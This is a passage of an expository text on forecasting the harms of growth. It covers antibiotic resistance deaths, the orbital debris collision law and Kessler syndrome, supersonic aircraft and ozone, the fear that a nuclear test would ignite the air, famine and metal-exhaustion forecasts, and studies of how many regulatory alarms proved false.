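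Some scientists also suggest that antibiotics have sped up bacterial evolution, because certain drugs prompt bacteria to exchange more genes and because strains that take up foreign DNA easily now survive more often. Landecker presents this as a hypothesis. The enrichment of plasmids with resistance genes is much better established, and it is enough to invalidate any forecast that assumes harm grows in proportion to use, because the damage from a dose depends on the genes that earlier doses have made common. A 1942 trial that measured how often penicillin failed could not show how the next thousand tonnes would change the bacteria.

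### Deaths now and in 2050

The most detailed estimates come from a study of the years 1990 to 2021, published in 2024 by the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project. It used hospital, laboratory and death records, with statistical models to fill the gaps. The study estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were "attributable" to resistance, meaning they would not have happened if the drugs could have treated the infections. It estimated that 4.71 million were "associated" with resistance, meaning they would not have happened if the people had had no infection at all.

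There were 1.06 million attributable deaths in 1990, so the total had barely changed in three decades. Over that period, deaths among children under five fell by more than half, largely because fewer of them caught serious infections, while deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80%. Orsini and colleagues give the study's forecast for 2050 as 1.91 million attributable deaths a year (range 1.56 to 2.26 million) and 8.22 million associated deaths (6.85 to 9.65 million). The estimates are weakest for poor countries, where few laboratories test for resistance.

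The World Health Organization collects test results directly from national laboratories. Its 2025 report found that about one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics, and that resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40% of the bacterium-drug combinations it tracked. These figures are measurements rather than model estimates, but they cover only patients who were tested. Where doctors order tests mainly after a first treatment has failed, the results overstate how common resistance is.

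Public debate has mostly used a much larger number. A 2014 report for the British prime minister said that resistance could kill 10 million people a year by 2050 if left unchecked. That figure assumed a sharp rise in resistance and twice as many infections, and it included HIV and malaria, which bacteria do not cause. In 2016 the epidemiologist Marlieke de Kraker and colleagues objected that the underlying data were too thin for a global forecast and that the report gave no range of uncertainty. Defenders of the figure regard it as an illustration of what could happen without action. The newer forecast of 8.22 million associated deaths is close to 10 million, but it counts everyone who dies with a resistant infection, including those whom a working drug would not have saved. The attributable figure is the fairer comparison, and it is about a fifth of the 10 million.

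## Satellites and space debris

Most satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. They travel at 7 to 8 km a second and often cross paths at relative speeds of 10 km a second or more. At that speed, a particle of a few grams carries as much energy as a hand grenade and can destroy a spacecraft, as Lafleur (2011) notes in *Extension of a Simple Mathematical Model for Orbital Debris Proliferation and Mitigation*.

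Dead satellites, used rocket stages and fragments of both share these orbits. The main process that removes this debris is drag from the thin upper atmosphere, which gradually pulls objects down until they burn up. Drag weakens quickly with height and strengthens when the Sun is active, because solar activity makes the upper air denser. Lafleur estimates that an intact satellite at 800 km takes about 100 years to come down if the Sun is at its most active, and over 1,000 years if it is quiet.

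In 1978 Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais of NASA predicted that satellites would begin to break up in random collisions around 2000, and that the fragments would cause further collisions. The first known accidental collision between two catalogued objects happened in 1991.

### A calculation borrowed from the asteroid belt

Kessler studied asteroids before he turned to satellites, and in *Estimate of particle densities and collision danger for spacecraft* (1971) he worked out the risk to a spacecraft crossing the asteroid belt. Astronomers already had a theory of how such belts develop. If two objects orbit the same body and both pass through the same distance from it, they will almost always collide eventually. Their fragments keep crossing that distance, so collisions become more frequent. Kessler, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *The Kessler Syndrome: Implications to Future Space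 Operations*, explain that this process can grind everything down to a flat ring of dust like Saturn's. Around the Earth, drag would remove the dust long before a ring could form.

Kessler and Cour-Palais (1978), in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites*, applied the theory to objects in Earth orbit. The calculation resembles the one physicists use for colliding gas molecules. A satellite moving at speed v relative to the others, with a collision cross-section σ, sweeps out a volume σv every second. If N objects are spread evenly through a volume V, it hits one of them N/V × σv times a second on average. Adding this up for all N objects, and halving the result so that each pair counts once, gives

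collisions per second = N²σv / 2V

Kessler and Cour-Palais used an American military catalogue of 3,866 objects and took 4 square metres as the average cross-section. The shell between 200 and 2,000 km has a volume of about 1.27 trillion cubic kilometres. With a relative speed of 10 km a second, the formula gives about 0.007 collisions a year. Kessler and Cour-Palais got 0.013, or one every 77 years, from a sample of 125 real orbits. Their figure is expected to be higher than the formula's, because real objects crowd into certain altitudes and meet more often than evenly spread ones.

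Debris from explosions grows in proportion to the number of objects in orbit, while debris from collisions grows as the square of that number. One collision in 77 years hardly seemed urgent when exploding rockets were constantly producing debris. Researchers found that 19 explosions of American upper stages had produced 42% of the catalogued objects. But even if explosions produced 100 times as much debris as collisions, the two amounts would be equal after a hundredfold increase in the number of objects.

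Each collision would also create several hundred fragments large enough to catalogue. Kessler and Cour-Palais therefore expected debris to keep increasing exponentially even if launches only replaced the objects that fell out of orbit.

### From 3,866 objects to 40,000

By 2009 the catalogue contained about 13,000 objects, more than three times as many as in the original calculation. In *The Kessler Syndrome*, Kessler (2009) squared this increase and concluded that the collision rate had risen more than tenfold, to about 0.13 catastrophic collisions a year, or one every eight years. A catastrophic collision is one that breaks up the whole satellite or rocket stage. NASA's much more detailed model gave nearly the same rate for collisions that produce debris.

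The European Space Agency (ESA) has since counted more than 39,000 catalogued objects, according to Kazinform's *How space debris became the biggest threat to space exploration*. A count of 40,000 is a little over ten times the 1978 figure, so the square law gives about 1.4 catastrophic collisions a year. The actual rate has been far lower. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, report no recent major collision between satellites and credit this to steering.

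Most active satellites can now change course when a tracking service warns of a close approach. SpaceX's Starlink, by far the largest constellation (a group of satellites that work as one system), made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres in the six months to November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes. ESA's count included about 9,300 active satellites. If all of them always avoided collisions, only the other 30,700 objects could collide with each other, and the calculated rate would fall to about 0.8 a year, which is still too high for steering to be the whole explanation.

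Altitude also matters, because objects in separate shells cannot collide. Ten shells with 4,000 objects each contain only about a tenth as many possible collisions as one shell with 40,000. Kessler and Cour-Palais assumed that the mix of orbits would stay the same as the total grew, and they expected most collisions between 800 and 1,000 km. Much of the recent growth has been at 350 to 550 km, where Starlink flies. Such changes in the mix can make estimates from the square law too high or too low. For example, packing many satellites into one narrow shell raises the number of encounters there by more than one would estimate from the total.

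The catalogue has also grown because tracking has improved. In 1976 about 5,000 objects in orbit were large enough to catalogue, but over a thousand had not yet been listed. Better sensors have since added smaller fragments, which are less likely to be hit and often too light to destroy a satellite. A count of 40,000 therefore overstates how much the danger has grown since 1978. The square law works well for similar objects that share an altitude and cannot steer, but the catalogue as a whole no longer fits that description.

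### How the 1978 forecast turned out

Kessler checked the forecast himself in 2009, a month after the first catastrophic accident. The 1978 paper had used three possible growth rates for the catalogue. It predicted 510 new objects a year, but the actual average was about 300, close to the lowest of the three rates, 320 a year. At 320 a year, the paper implied a first collision around 2000 and a second by 2009, both catastrophic.

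Kessler and colleagues list four accidental collisions between catalogued objects up to early 2010.

| Date | Objects | Altitude | Catalogued fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1991 | Cosmos 1934 and debris from Cosmos 926 | 980 km | 2 |
| July 1996 | The satellite Cerise and a fragment of an Ariane rocket | 685 km | 1 |
| January 2005 | An American rocket stage and a fragment from a Chinese explosion | 885 km | 4 |
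| February 2009 | Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 | 790 km | More than 1,500 |

Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, collided with Cosmos 2251, a defunct Russian one, over Siberia at about 11.6 km a second. Trackers have now catalogued 2,375 fragments. Thiele and colleagues attribute the accident mainly to operators not sharing enough information about their planned manoeuvres.

There were twice as many collisions as the forecast implied but only half as many catastrophic ones. These numbers are too small to prove much. If the true expectation was two catastrophic collisions, the chance of seeing one or none was about 41%. Still, Kessler and colleagues identified two errors that partly cancel out. The predicted collision rate would fit the observations if the cross-section were about 50% larger than the 1978 paper assumed. The paper also treated every collision as catastrophic,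 but under NASA's newer model only 45% would be, because many catalogued fragments are too light to break up a whole satellite.

The catalogue grew more slowly than expected partly because engineers began changing the design or operation of upper stages that tended to explode in the early 1980s. An unusually active Sun also brought down many fragments, and the collapse of the Soviet Union reduced launches. Much of this progress was lost in January 2007, when China deliberately destroyed its old weather satellite Fengyun-1C at an altitude of 860 km. The test produced more than 3,500 catalogued fragments, and Lafleur says it raised the amount of debris in orbit by 25%. Together, the test and the 2009 satellite collision returned the catalogue to its long-term trend of about 300 new objects a year.

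The paper predicted roughly how much small debris measurements would find by the 1990s, but it attributed that debris to collisions. There had been no catastrophic accidents, and most of the debris came from sources that nobody had identified in 1978, including flecks of paint, exhaust from solid-fuel rockets and coolant that had leaked from nuclear reactors in orbit.

Collisions have also taken longer to become the main source of debris than the theory might suggest. According to ESA's annual report on the space environment (ESA, 2026), breakups from other causes still produce the most debris. About ten accidental breakups a year have occurred over the past two decades. In 2024, trackers added more than 3,000 fragments to the catalogue, mostly from propulsion system failures.

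### Why the cascade would be slow

John Gabbard, who kept an unofficial record of satellite breakups at the North American air defence command, coined the term "Kessler syndrome" while talking to a reporter soon after the 1978 paper. Journalists and film-makers later used it for a far more sudden process than the paper described. In an episode of the Japanese animated series *Planetes*, for example, colliding debris quickly multiplies into billions of pieces and cuts the Earth off from space.

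Kessler's 1978 paper predicted that random collisions would produce more and more small debris, until it endangered spacecraft more than natural meteoroids do. He never meant that this cascade would take only days or months. At the densities of 2010, he and his colleagues expected a significant change in the amount of small debris to take decades. Kessler made an exception for reckless expansion with large constellations, huge structures and anti-satellite weapons, which could create conditions in which one satellite's failure led to many others in much less than a year. He gave no density at which this would begin.

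### Critical density

Whether debris keeps multiplying depends on how fast collisions create fragments and how fast drag removes them. Lewis and Kessler (2025), in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, estimated both rates from the fragments of real collisions and laboratory tests. They found that a typical catastrophic collision produces about 112 fragments heavy enough to destroy another satellite of the same mass. At 10 km a second, a 0.6 kg fragment can break up a 750 kg satellite.

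Suppose the fragments from one breakup destroy an average of R other satellites before drag removes the fragments. Those breakups cause R² more, then R³, and so on. If R is below 1, the total number of breakups, including the original, is 1/(1−R), which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. At R = 1 the total has no limit. R is proportional to the number of intact satellites and rocket stages in the region, so it reaches 1 at a critical number of them.

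Lewis and Kessler call this the runaway threshold. They also calculate a lower "unstable" threshold, above which the number of fragments will rise from its present level but eventually settle. In 1999 the region between 800 and 970 km was above the runaway threshold. By March 2025 nearly all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 km were at or above it. The estimated thresholds hardly changed over that period, but the number of satellites rose steeply.

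Not everyone accepts that there is a tipping point. In *Space Debris as an Epidemic*, Finkleman uses methods from epidemiology to argue that fragments will multiply quickly with or without one, then level off at a more hazardous density. The disagreement is limited, because Kessler and colleagues agree that the number of fragments cannot become infinite, which would require operators to replace every destroyed satellite forever. Their threshold is the number of satellites that operators cannot maintain without the debris continuing to grow. It does not indicate how fast the debris will grow, and above 1,000 km the growth may be very slow.

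A more serious objection is that the 2025 calculation assumed that no satellites could steer, although many at 520 to 620 km can. Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, says this probably made the earlier result too pessimistic. His model includes avoidance manoeuvres and the disposal of old satellites, and it considers each constellation alone in an otherwise empty orbit. Even so, nine of the 16 constellations he examined, most of them still planned or incomplete, could exceed one of the thresholds under reasonable assumptions about their satellites. Six could exceed the runaway threshold.

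Whether a satellite system exceeds the unstable or runaway threshold depends more on the strength of atmospheric drag, which removes debris, than on the number of satellites. One planned Starlink system of 15,000 satellites stayed below both thresholds, while a planned Eutelsat system of 528 exceeded the unstable one. For one type of satellite, the unstable threshold at 700 km is about 4,800 satellites and the runaway threshold is about 40,000. At 1,800 km, where there is almost no drag, both are below eight.

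The atmospheric drag that removes debris from orbit may be weakening. Scientific American reports that the upper atmosphere is cooling and thinning, so debris stays up longer. Greenhouse gases cause this cooling, which means that growth in one quantity can lower the threshold at which another becomes harmful.

### What would happen if launches stopped

In 2006 J.-C. Liou and Nicholas Johnson of NASA simulated a future in which nobody launched anything after 2004. Chance plays a large part in collisions, so they ran the model many times and averaged the results. According to SpaceNews, the amount of debris stayed roughly constant for about 50 years and then rose. At first, atmospheric drag removed debris about as fast as new fragments appeared, but collisions and explosions among the objects already in orbit eventually produced fragments faster than drag removed them.

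The problem was worst at altitudes between 900 and 1,000 km, where there were about 500 intact objects and the runaway threshold was about 400. Without new launches, collisions and drag would eventually bring the number of intact objects below 400, but the lag is so long that fragments were still increasing when the simulation ended after 200 years.

ESA's 2026 report includes a similar calculation, which ESA planned to update later that year. It starts from the objects in orbit on 1 January 2025, and ESA ran each scenario 100 times over 200 years. Debris in low Earth orbit increased even with no further launches and with explosions declining to zero over 18 years. If present trends in launches, explosions and disposal continued, the collision rate rose exponentially. The overall risk reached four times ESA's target for a sustainable environment, which is based on 2014 launch traffic and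 good compliance with disposal rules. ESA acknowledges that any such target is a subjective choice.

ESA also estimated how much each kind of object adds to the long-term risk. Inactive objects account for 96% of it, with old rocket stages making up 65%, while constellations account for only 3%. That small share depends on the assumption that 90% of active satellites successfully leave orbit at the end of their lives.

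Much of the risk comes from a few large objects, so removing them could help a great deal. Kessler and colleagues reported a simulation in which operators disposed of 90% of new satellites and rocket stages on time and retrieved five of the most dangerous old objects every year. The number of catalogued fragments then stayed at about its 2010 level.

### The CRASH Clock

Simulations over 200 years provide little information about how much today's satellites depend on constant steering. To measure this, Thiele and colleagues proposed the CRASH Clock (Collision Realization And Significant Harm), which estimates the average time until a possible collision if all satellites stopped manoeuvring. They might stop after a severe solar storm or a major software failure.

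The calculation uses the same physics as the 1978 paper. For each thin shell of altitude, with volume V and typical relative speed v, the collision rate is

Γ = ½ vV Σ nᵢnⱼAᵢⱼ

Here nᵢ and nⱼ are the densities of two kinds of object, such as satellites and debris, and Aᵢⱼ is the cross-section for a collision between them. The sum over every i and j counts each pair of objects twice, and the factor of ½ corrects for this. The clock is the inverse of the total rate across all shells.

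The clock, which gives the expected time to a possible collision if satellites stop manoeuvring, fell from 164 days in January 2018 to 5.5 days in June 2025. If the rate of possible collisions grows with the square of the density of objects, a five- or sixfold rise in density is enough to shorten the wait thirtyfold. The chance of at least one possible collision in the first 24 hours without manoeuvres rose from less than 1% in 2018 to 17% in June 2025. By 4 May 2026 the clock had fallen to 2.5 days, which raises that chance to about 33%.

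These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The first version gave 121 days for 2018 and 2.8 days for June 2025. For the busiest Starlink shell, the calculated time between approaches closer than 1 km was 11 minutes in the first version and 22 in the revision. The first version's formula has no factor of ½, so it seems to count each pair of satellites twice, which would explain the exact doubling. By a consistent method, the clock more than halved in a year, but comparing the original 2.8 days with the latest 2.5 would suggest that it had barely changed.

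The result also depends heavily on the cross-sections. Thiele and colleagues based their main figures on lengths of 10 metres, 5 metres and 10 centimetres for different kinds of encounter. They chose large values deliberately, so the clock includes approaches that could lead to a collision as well as those that probably would. If the two larger lengths are reduced to 4.8 and 2.4 metres, the clock rises to 23 days for June 2025 and 701 days for 2018. It still falls about thirtyfold between the two dates, so that ratio is much more reliable than either number of days.

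The method also assumes that satellites are scattered at random within each shell, whereas operators arrange constellations to keep their satellites apart. That arrangement would take some time to break down after manoeuvres stopped. Thiele and colleagues tested the assumption by simulating the actual orbits for a month. In the June 2025 simulation, objects came within 1 km of each other every 44 seconds on average, compared with 36 seconds in the simple calculation. This supports the method for close approaches, but the simulation recorded too few extremely close ones to test the collision rate.

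The clock does not measure the probability that all satellites will stop steering at once, and a brief or partial failure would be much less dangerous. A widespread failure is possible, though. During the solar storm of May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low Earth orbit manoeuvred within three days, and changing drag made their positions hard to predict. The storm of 1859 was at least twice as strong.

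Thiele and colleagues stress that the clock does not show when a runaway cascade would begin. They compare a major collision to the Exxon Valdez oil spill because it would be a serious accident, but operations would continue at higher risk. The clock is most useful as a warning that the absence of major collisions shows that steering has worked so far, but gives little indication of how dangerous these orbits would be without it.

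### Metals from satellites that burn up

The usual remedy for debris is to bring old satellites down. In 2023 ESA began requiring its spacecraft to leave low Earth orbit within five years of the end of their missions, instead of 25, and American regulators have a similar rule. As launches and disposal both increase, more objects burn up in the atmosphere. About 1,200 intact satellites and rocket stages re-entered in 2025.

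Much of a satellite is aluminium, which turns into tiny oxide particles when the satellite burns up on re-entry. These drift down into the stratosphere. In 2023 Daniel Murphy and colleagues reported that about 10% of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled there contained aluminium and other metals from spacecraft. Researchers don't yet know how much harm this does, or whether the metals change how the particles reflect sunlight or speed up the chlorine reactions that destroy ozone.

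The amount of metal from burning satellites could grow by orders of magnitude before researchers learn its effects. The largest constellation in Lewis's study, a proposed SpaceX system of orbiting data centres, would have a million satellites. If each lasted five years, 200,000 would burn up every year, about 170 times the number of intact objects that re-entered in 2025. If each weighed 575 kg, as a current Starlink satellite does, their total mass would be 115,000 tonnes a year, and SpaceX has said the new satellites would weigh about five times as much.

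## Warnings about growth that did not come true

Scientists have also predicted that growth would cause harms that never appeared. In the early 1970s they expected a large fleet of supersonic airliners to damage the ozone layer, but nobody built the fleet. Physicists working on the first atomic bomb asked whether it could ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. Other scientists forecast mass famine and metal shortages, but underestimated how far farmers, miners and manufacturers would adapt.

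### Supersonic airliners and ozone

In the late 1960s the American government was funding a supersonic airliner that would cruise about 20 km up, in the stratosphere. The heat of jet engines makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitric oxide. A 1970 study organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology considered a fleet of 500 of these aircraft and concluded that nitrogen oxides "may be neglected".

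Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, disagreed. As Johnston argued in *Catalytic Reduction of Stratospheric Ozone by Nitrogen Oxides*, nitric oxide destroys ozone in a catalytic cycle like that of chlorine:

NO + O3 → NO2 + O2

NO2 + O → NO + O2

In August 1971 Harold Johnston published a calculation that 500 supersonic aircraft would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 3 to 23%, depending on how their exhaust spread through the stratosphere.

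Wofsy and McElroy, in *HOx, NOx, and ClOx* (1974), estimated that one supersonic transport carrying 600 passengers would emit as much nitrogen oxide as seven Concordes, the smaller supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing. By their figures, 500 such transports would add about 290 million molecules of nitrogen oxide a second above every square centimetre of the Earth. That is about 2 to 12 times the natural supply that Molina and Rowland used in their work on chlorofluorocarbons.

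The Department of Transportation commissioned a large study of the danger even though Congress had stopped funding the American SST in March 1971. Time's *Pre-Mortem on the SST* (1974) reported that one part of the study, an MIT model of 500 aircraft flying eight hours a day, supported the fears. The study as a whole predicted that 100 large aircraft at 20 km would reduce ozone by 0.88% or 1.74% (later accounts differ). If the loss grew in proportion to the number of aircraft, 500 would destroy about 4% or 9% of the ozone, which is within Johnston's range.

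The estimate changed sign after laboratories found in the late 1970s that nitric oxide reacts with hydroperoxyl (HO2) much faster than they had thought. This reaction starts a chain that makes ozone, and it also produces hydroxyl, which inactivates nitrogen dioxide. With the new rate, models predicted that a moderate fleet would slightly increase total ozone.

A decade later, the estimate was again a loss of ozone, about 15% for a fleet that Boeing was then proposing, as Johnston reported in *Topical Review of Stratospheric Aircraft and Global Ozone*. The calculation used newer reaction rates and a model that included latitude as well as altitude. *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, a 1999 IPCC report, found that the effect would probably be small if engines emitted only about 5 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilogram of fuel.

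| Date of estimate | Fleet | Change in total ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 500 aircraft at 20 km | −3 to −23% |
| 1974 | 100 large aircraft at 20 km | −0.88% or −1.74% |
| Late 1970s | 100 aircraft at 20 km | +0.03 to +0.12% |
| About 1990 | Boeing's proposed fleet at 20 km | About −15% |
| 1999 | 1,000 low-emission aircraft in 2050 | −3.5 to +1%, northern hemisphere only |

The rows assume different fleets and engines, so they are not successive estimates of the same quantity. But the change of sign in the late 1970s is real and came mostly from laboratory chemistry. The IPCC's best estimate was a loss of 1%, and it rated its confidence in the calculation for 2050 as "poor".

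The effect of added nitrogen oxides on ozone also depends on how much chlorine the stratosphere contains, because chlorine and nitrogen oxides can inactivate each other. In *Ozone Calculations With Large Nitrous Oxide and Chlorine Changes*, Kinnison, Johnston and Wuebbles (1988) calculated the effect of doubling nitrous oxide, the main natural source of stratospheric nitrogen oxides. At the chlorine level of about 1960, the doubling destroyed 10% of the ozone. With about 20 times as much chlorine, it reduced the total ozone loss from 24% to 17%. The effect changed from harmful to helpful at about 10 parts per billion of chlorine. The real level peaked at under 4 parts per billion, so added nitrogen oxides would still have been harmful.

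Airlines flew only 14 Concordes. Wofsy and McElroy calculated that 775 of them would reduce the ozone above 28 km by 3%. At that rate, 14 would reduce it by about 0.05%, far too little to measure. We therefore can't tell from the ozone record whether Johnston was right about 500 much larger aircraft.

According to *Aviation and the Global Atmosphere*, concern about ozone helped to end the American project, together with airport noise and poor economics. Congress did discuss ozone, but Johnston's paper appeared five months after the vote, so the cancellation was not simply a response to his warning. He was right that the nitrogen oxides could not be neglected, but the size of the ozone loss remained uncertain for decades, so the case does not count as either a false alarm or a disaster averted.

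### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release energy and heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in full in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test.

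A nuclear fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated the two rates at each temperature. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In their most pessimistic version, nuclei reacted whenever they touched, even at energies where electrical repulsion would normally keep them apart. Each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, all of which stayed in the air nearby.

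The main energy loss came from electrons, which take energy from hot nuclei and radiate it away when the electric fields of other nuclei deflect them. This radiation escapes without heating the surroundings because air is so transparent to it. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

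The ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter, reaching a minimum of about 1.6 at just over 100 billion degrees. Losses therefore exceeded gains even with the exaggerated reaction rate. No bomb of the time could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would have to be about 57 metres in radius, or fast particles would escape before they had shared their energy. Heating it would take the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if none of the energy escaped as radiation. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki had fissioned about one kilogram. In a larger hot region, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and take more energy from them.

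A calculation could settle this question because it needed only an upper limit on the gains and a reliable figure for the losses. Physicists knew what air is made of and how electrons radiate, and the size of a nucleus limits how often nuclei can collide. Ozone forecasters had a harder problem. The model that Kinnison and colleagues used contained 119 chemical reactions and 46 reactions driven by light. Because some of these made ozone and others destroyed it, exaggerating every rate would not have given a worst case.

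Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still called for more work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. No later nuclear test ignited the air, including the 1961 test of a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT).

Nuclear physicists could also be badly wrong about a bomb. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test with the code name Castle Bravo. Its designers expected about 5 megatons, but it released 15. Most of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-7, which they had treated as inert. Fast neutrons split it:

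⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n

The ³H is tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, so the bomb had far more fuel than its designers had calculated. The extra fusion also released neutrons that split more of the bomb's uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

Castle Bravo's designers had set the rate of one reaction to zero, much as early ozone models had left out reactions on cloud particles. The resulting error was a factor of three, larger than the smallest safety margin in the ignition report, which was 1.6. That margin would have been worthless if it had come from a best estimate like the one for Castle Bravo. It was reassuring because it came from a worst case that covered nitrogen reactions as a group, and because the report's authors had separately checked whether hydrogen from water vapour could add much energy.

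### Famine and exhausted metals

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over" and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began. The world then had about 3.5 billion people, and the population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years.

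Famines killed a few million people in the 1970s, roughly a hundredth of the number Ehrlich had forecast, and war and politics contributed to several of these famines. The world population has since passed 8 billion, and average food supply per person has risen. Ehrlich correctly predicted that the population would keep growing quickly for decades, but he wrongly expected food production to fall behind.

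Plant breeders had already developed wheat with short, stiff stems. Ordinary wheat grows tall and falls over when farmers give it a lot of fertiliser, while the short varieties put more of their growth into grain. India imported large amounts of the seed in 1966, and its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

Forecasts that metals would run out made a similar mistake. Suppose known reserves are R, yearly use is U and use grows at a rate g. The reserves then last

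t = ln(1 + gR/U) / g years

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by MIT researchers, put copper reserves at 308 million tons, enough for 36 years at constant use. If use grew by 4.6% a year, they would last 21 years. Five times the reserves would last only 48 years, because the growing use would soon consume the extra supply. The researchers presented these figures to illustrate how growth shortens the life of a fixed stock, and the arithmetic is correct.

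But reserves include only the deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably with current methods and prices, so the total can change. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, which makes it worthwhile to search for new deposits, mine poorer ore and recycle scrap. Customers also look for substitutes, as telephone companies did when they replaced copper cables with glass fibre. Miners have extracted more than 500 million tonnes of copper since 1972, yet known reserves are now about a billion tonnes.

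The economist Julian Simon was so confident in this process that he offered to bet on it. He let Ehrlich choose any raw materials and any period longer than a year. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay them the difference if the $1,000 bundle cost more after ten years, allowing for inflation, and they would pay him if it cost less. The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

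Simon was also lucky with the dates. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of commodity booms, then fell in the recession that followed, and an international cartel that had supported the price of tin collapsed in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski later applied the terms of the bet to other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The bet therefore does not prove that metals always get cheaper. But their finding does not support the forecast of exhaustion, because prices can rise over many decades without a metal running out. World copper production has grown more than fortyfold since 1900 with no lasting rise in the real price.

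Adaptation worked because scarcity raised the price of metal, which gave the people who used it a reason to act early. But companies that released carbon dioxide or chlorofluorocarbons paid nothing for the damage, most of which fell on other people years later. Adaptation also takes time and investment. Plant breeders had been working on the new wheat since the 1940s, and without it India's shortages in the 1960s could have become much worse.

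### How many alarms were false?

Critics of regulation often argue that governments act on many dangers that do not exist. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim by reviewing 88 alleged cases for the European Environment Agency. They counted a case as a mistake only if a government had taken measures and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. For this evidence, they relied first on reviews by international bodies, then on national reviews, and on individual studies where neither existed.

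Their list of cases gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| No government regulated it | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk could have created another | 6 |
| The regulation was a mistake | 4 |

Besides the swine flu vaccinations of 1976, the four mistakes included a requirement to label the sweetener saccharin as a possible cause of cancer. Saccharin causes cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that does not seem to apply to people. American regulators also delayed approval of food irradiation, which kills bacteria. In the fourth case, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in 1971 because it expected a plant disease to destroy much of the crop again. The disease returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different.

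The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the method was biased towards finding real risks. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a response to an earlier version of the study, he objected that it had classed risks as real when nobody had shown any harm. In some cases, he wrote, the study had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as proof of a cause. If he is right, some of the 28 "real" risks belong among the unsettled ones or the mistakes.

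The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, objected in an essay on Cambridge Network that a scare without regulation could never count as a false alarm. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, for example, led many British parents to refuse it, but no government restricted the vaccine. (The essay wrongly says that Hansen and Tickner considered the evidence on this vaccine unsettled. They put it among the unregulated alarms and reported that large studies had found no link.)

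The share of false alarms depends on how they are defined. If only the 28 real risks and the four mistakes count as settled, one case in eight was a false alarm. If all 11 unregulated alarms also count as false, the share rises to 15 out of 43, or about a third. That share is probably too high, because the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that did injure women. It is still close to the 13 out of 31 that Mazur found in his sample of public controversies.

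Neither share measures how often warnings in general are false. The 88 cases came mostly from books by people who thought regulators overreacted, so they probably include unusually many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They also conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that false alarms are rare compared with ignored warnings. The first count shows that critics' lists are unreliable, but the study has no similar count of ignored warnings, which it would need to support the comparison.

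### False alarms and heeded warnings

When a predicted disaster does not happen, the warning may have been false, or people may have prevented the harm by acting on it. The best way to tell is to look for a place or group where nobody took the precaution.

In January 1976 a new swine flu virus infected 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919. Some scientists believed that major epidemics came every 11 years, which made 1977 the next likely date, and as far as they knew, every new strain had caused one. The government planned to vaccinate 200 million people but reached only 40 million. The virus did not return among the other 160 million, or anywhere else in the world that winter, so the vaccine cannot have stopped it.

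The vaccination program also caused a harm that only appeared at scale. About one vaccinated person in 100,000 to 200,000 developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At that rate, 40 million vaccinations would lead to 200 to 400 cases, but there would probably be none in a trial of 5,000 people. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

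The warning about nitrites in cured meat was heeded, and critics later called it a scare. Nitrites prevent botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can form cancer-causing nitrosamines. From 1978 American regulators made bacon producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction. Within about a year nearly all bacon was free of measurable nitrosamines. Hansen and Tickner point out that a ban would have replaced one risk with another, but that does not mean the original concern was unfounded.

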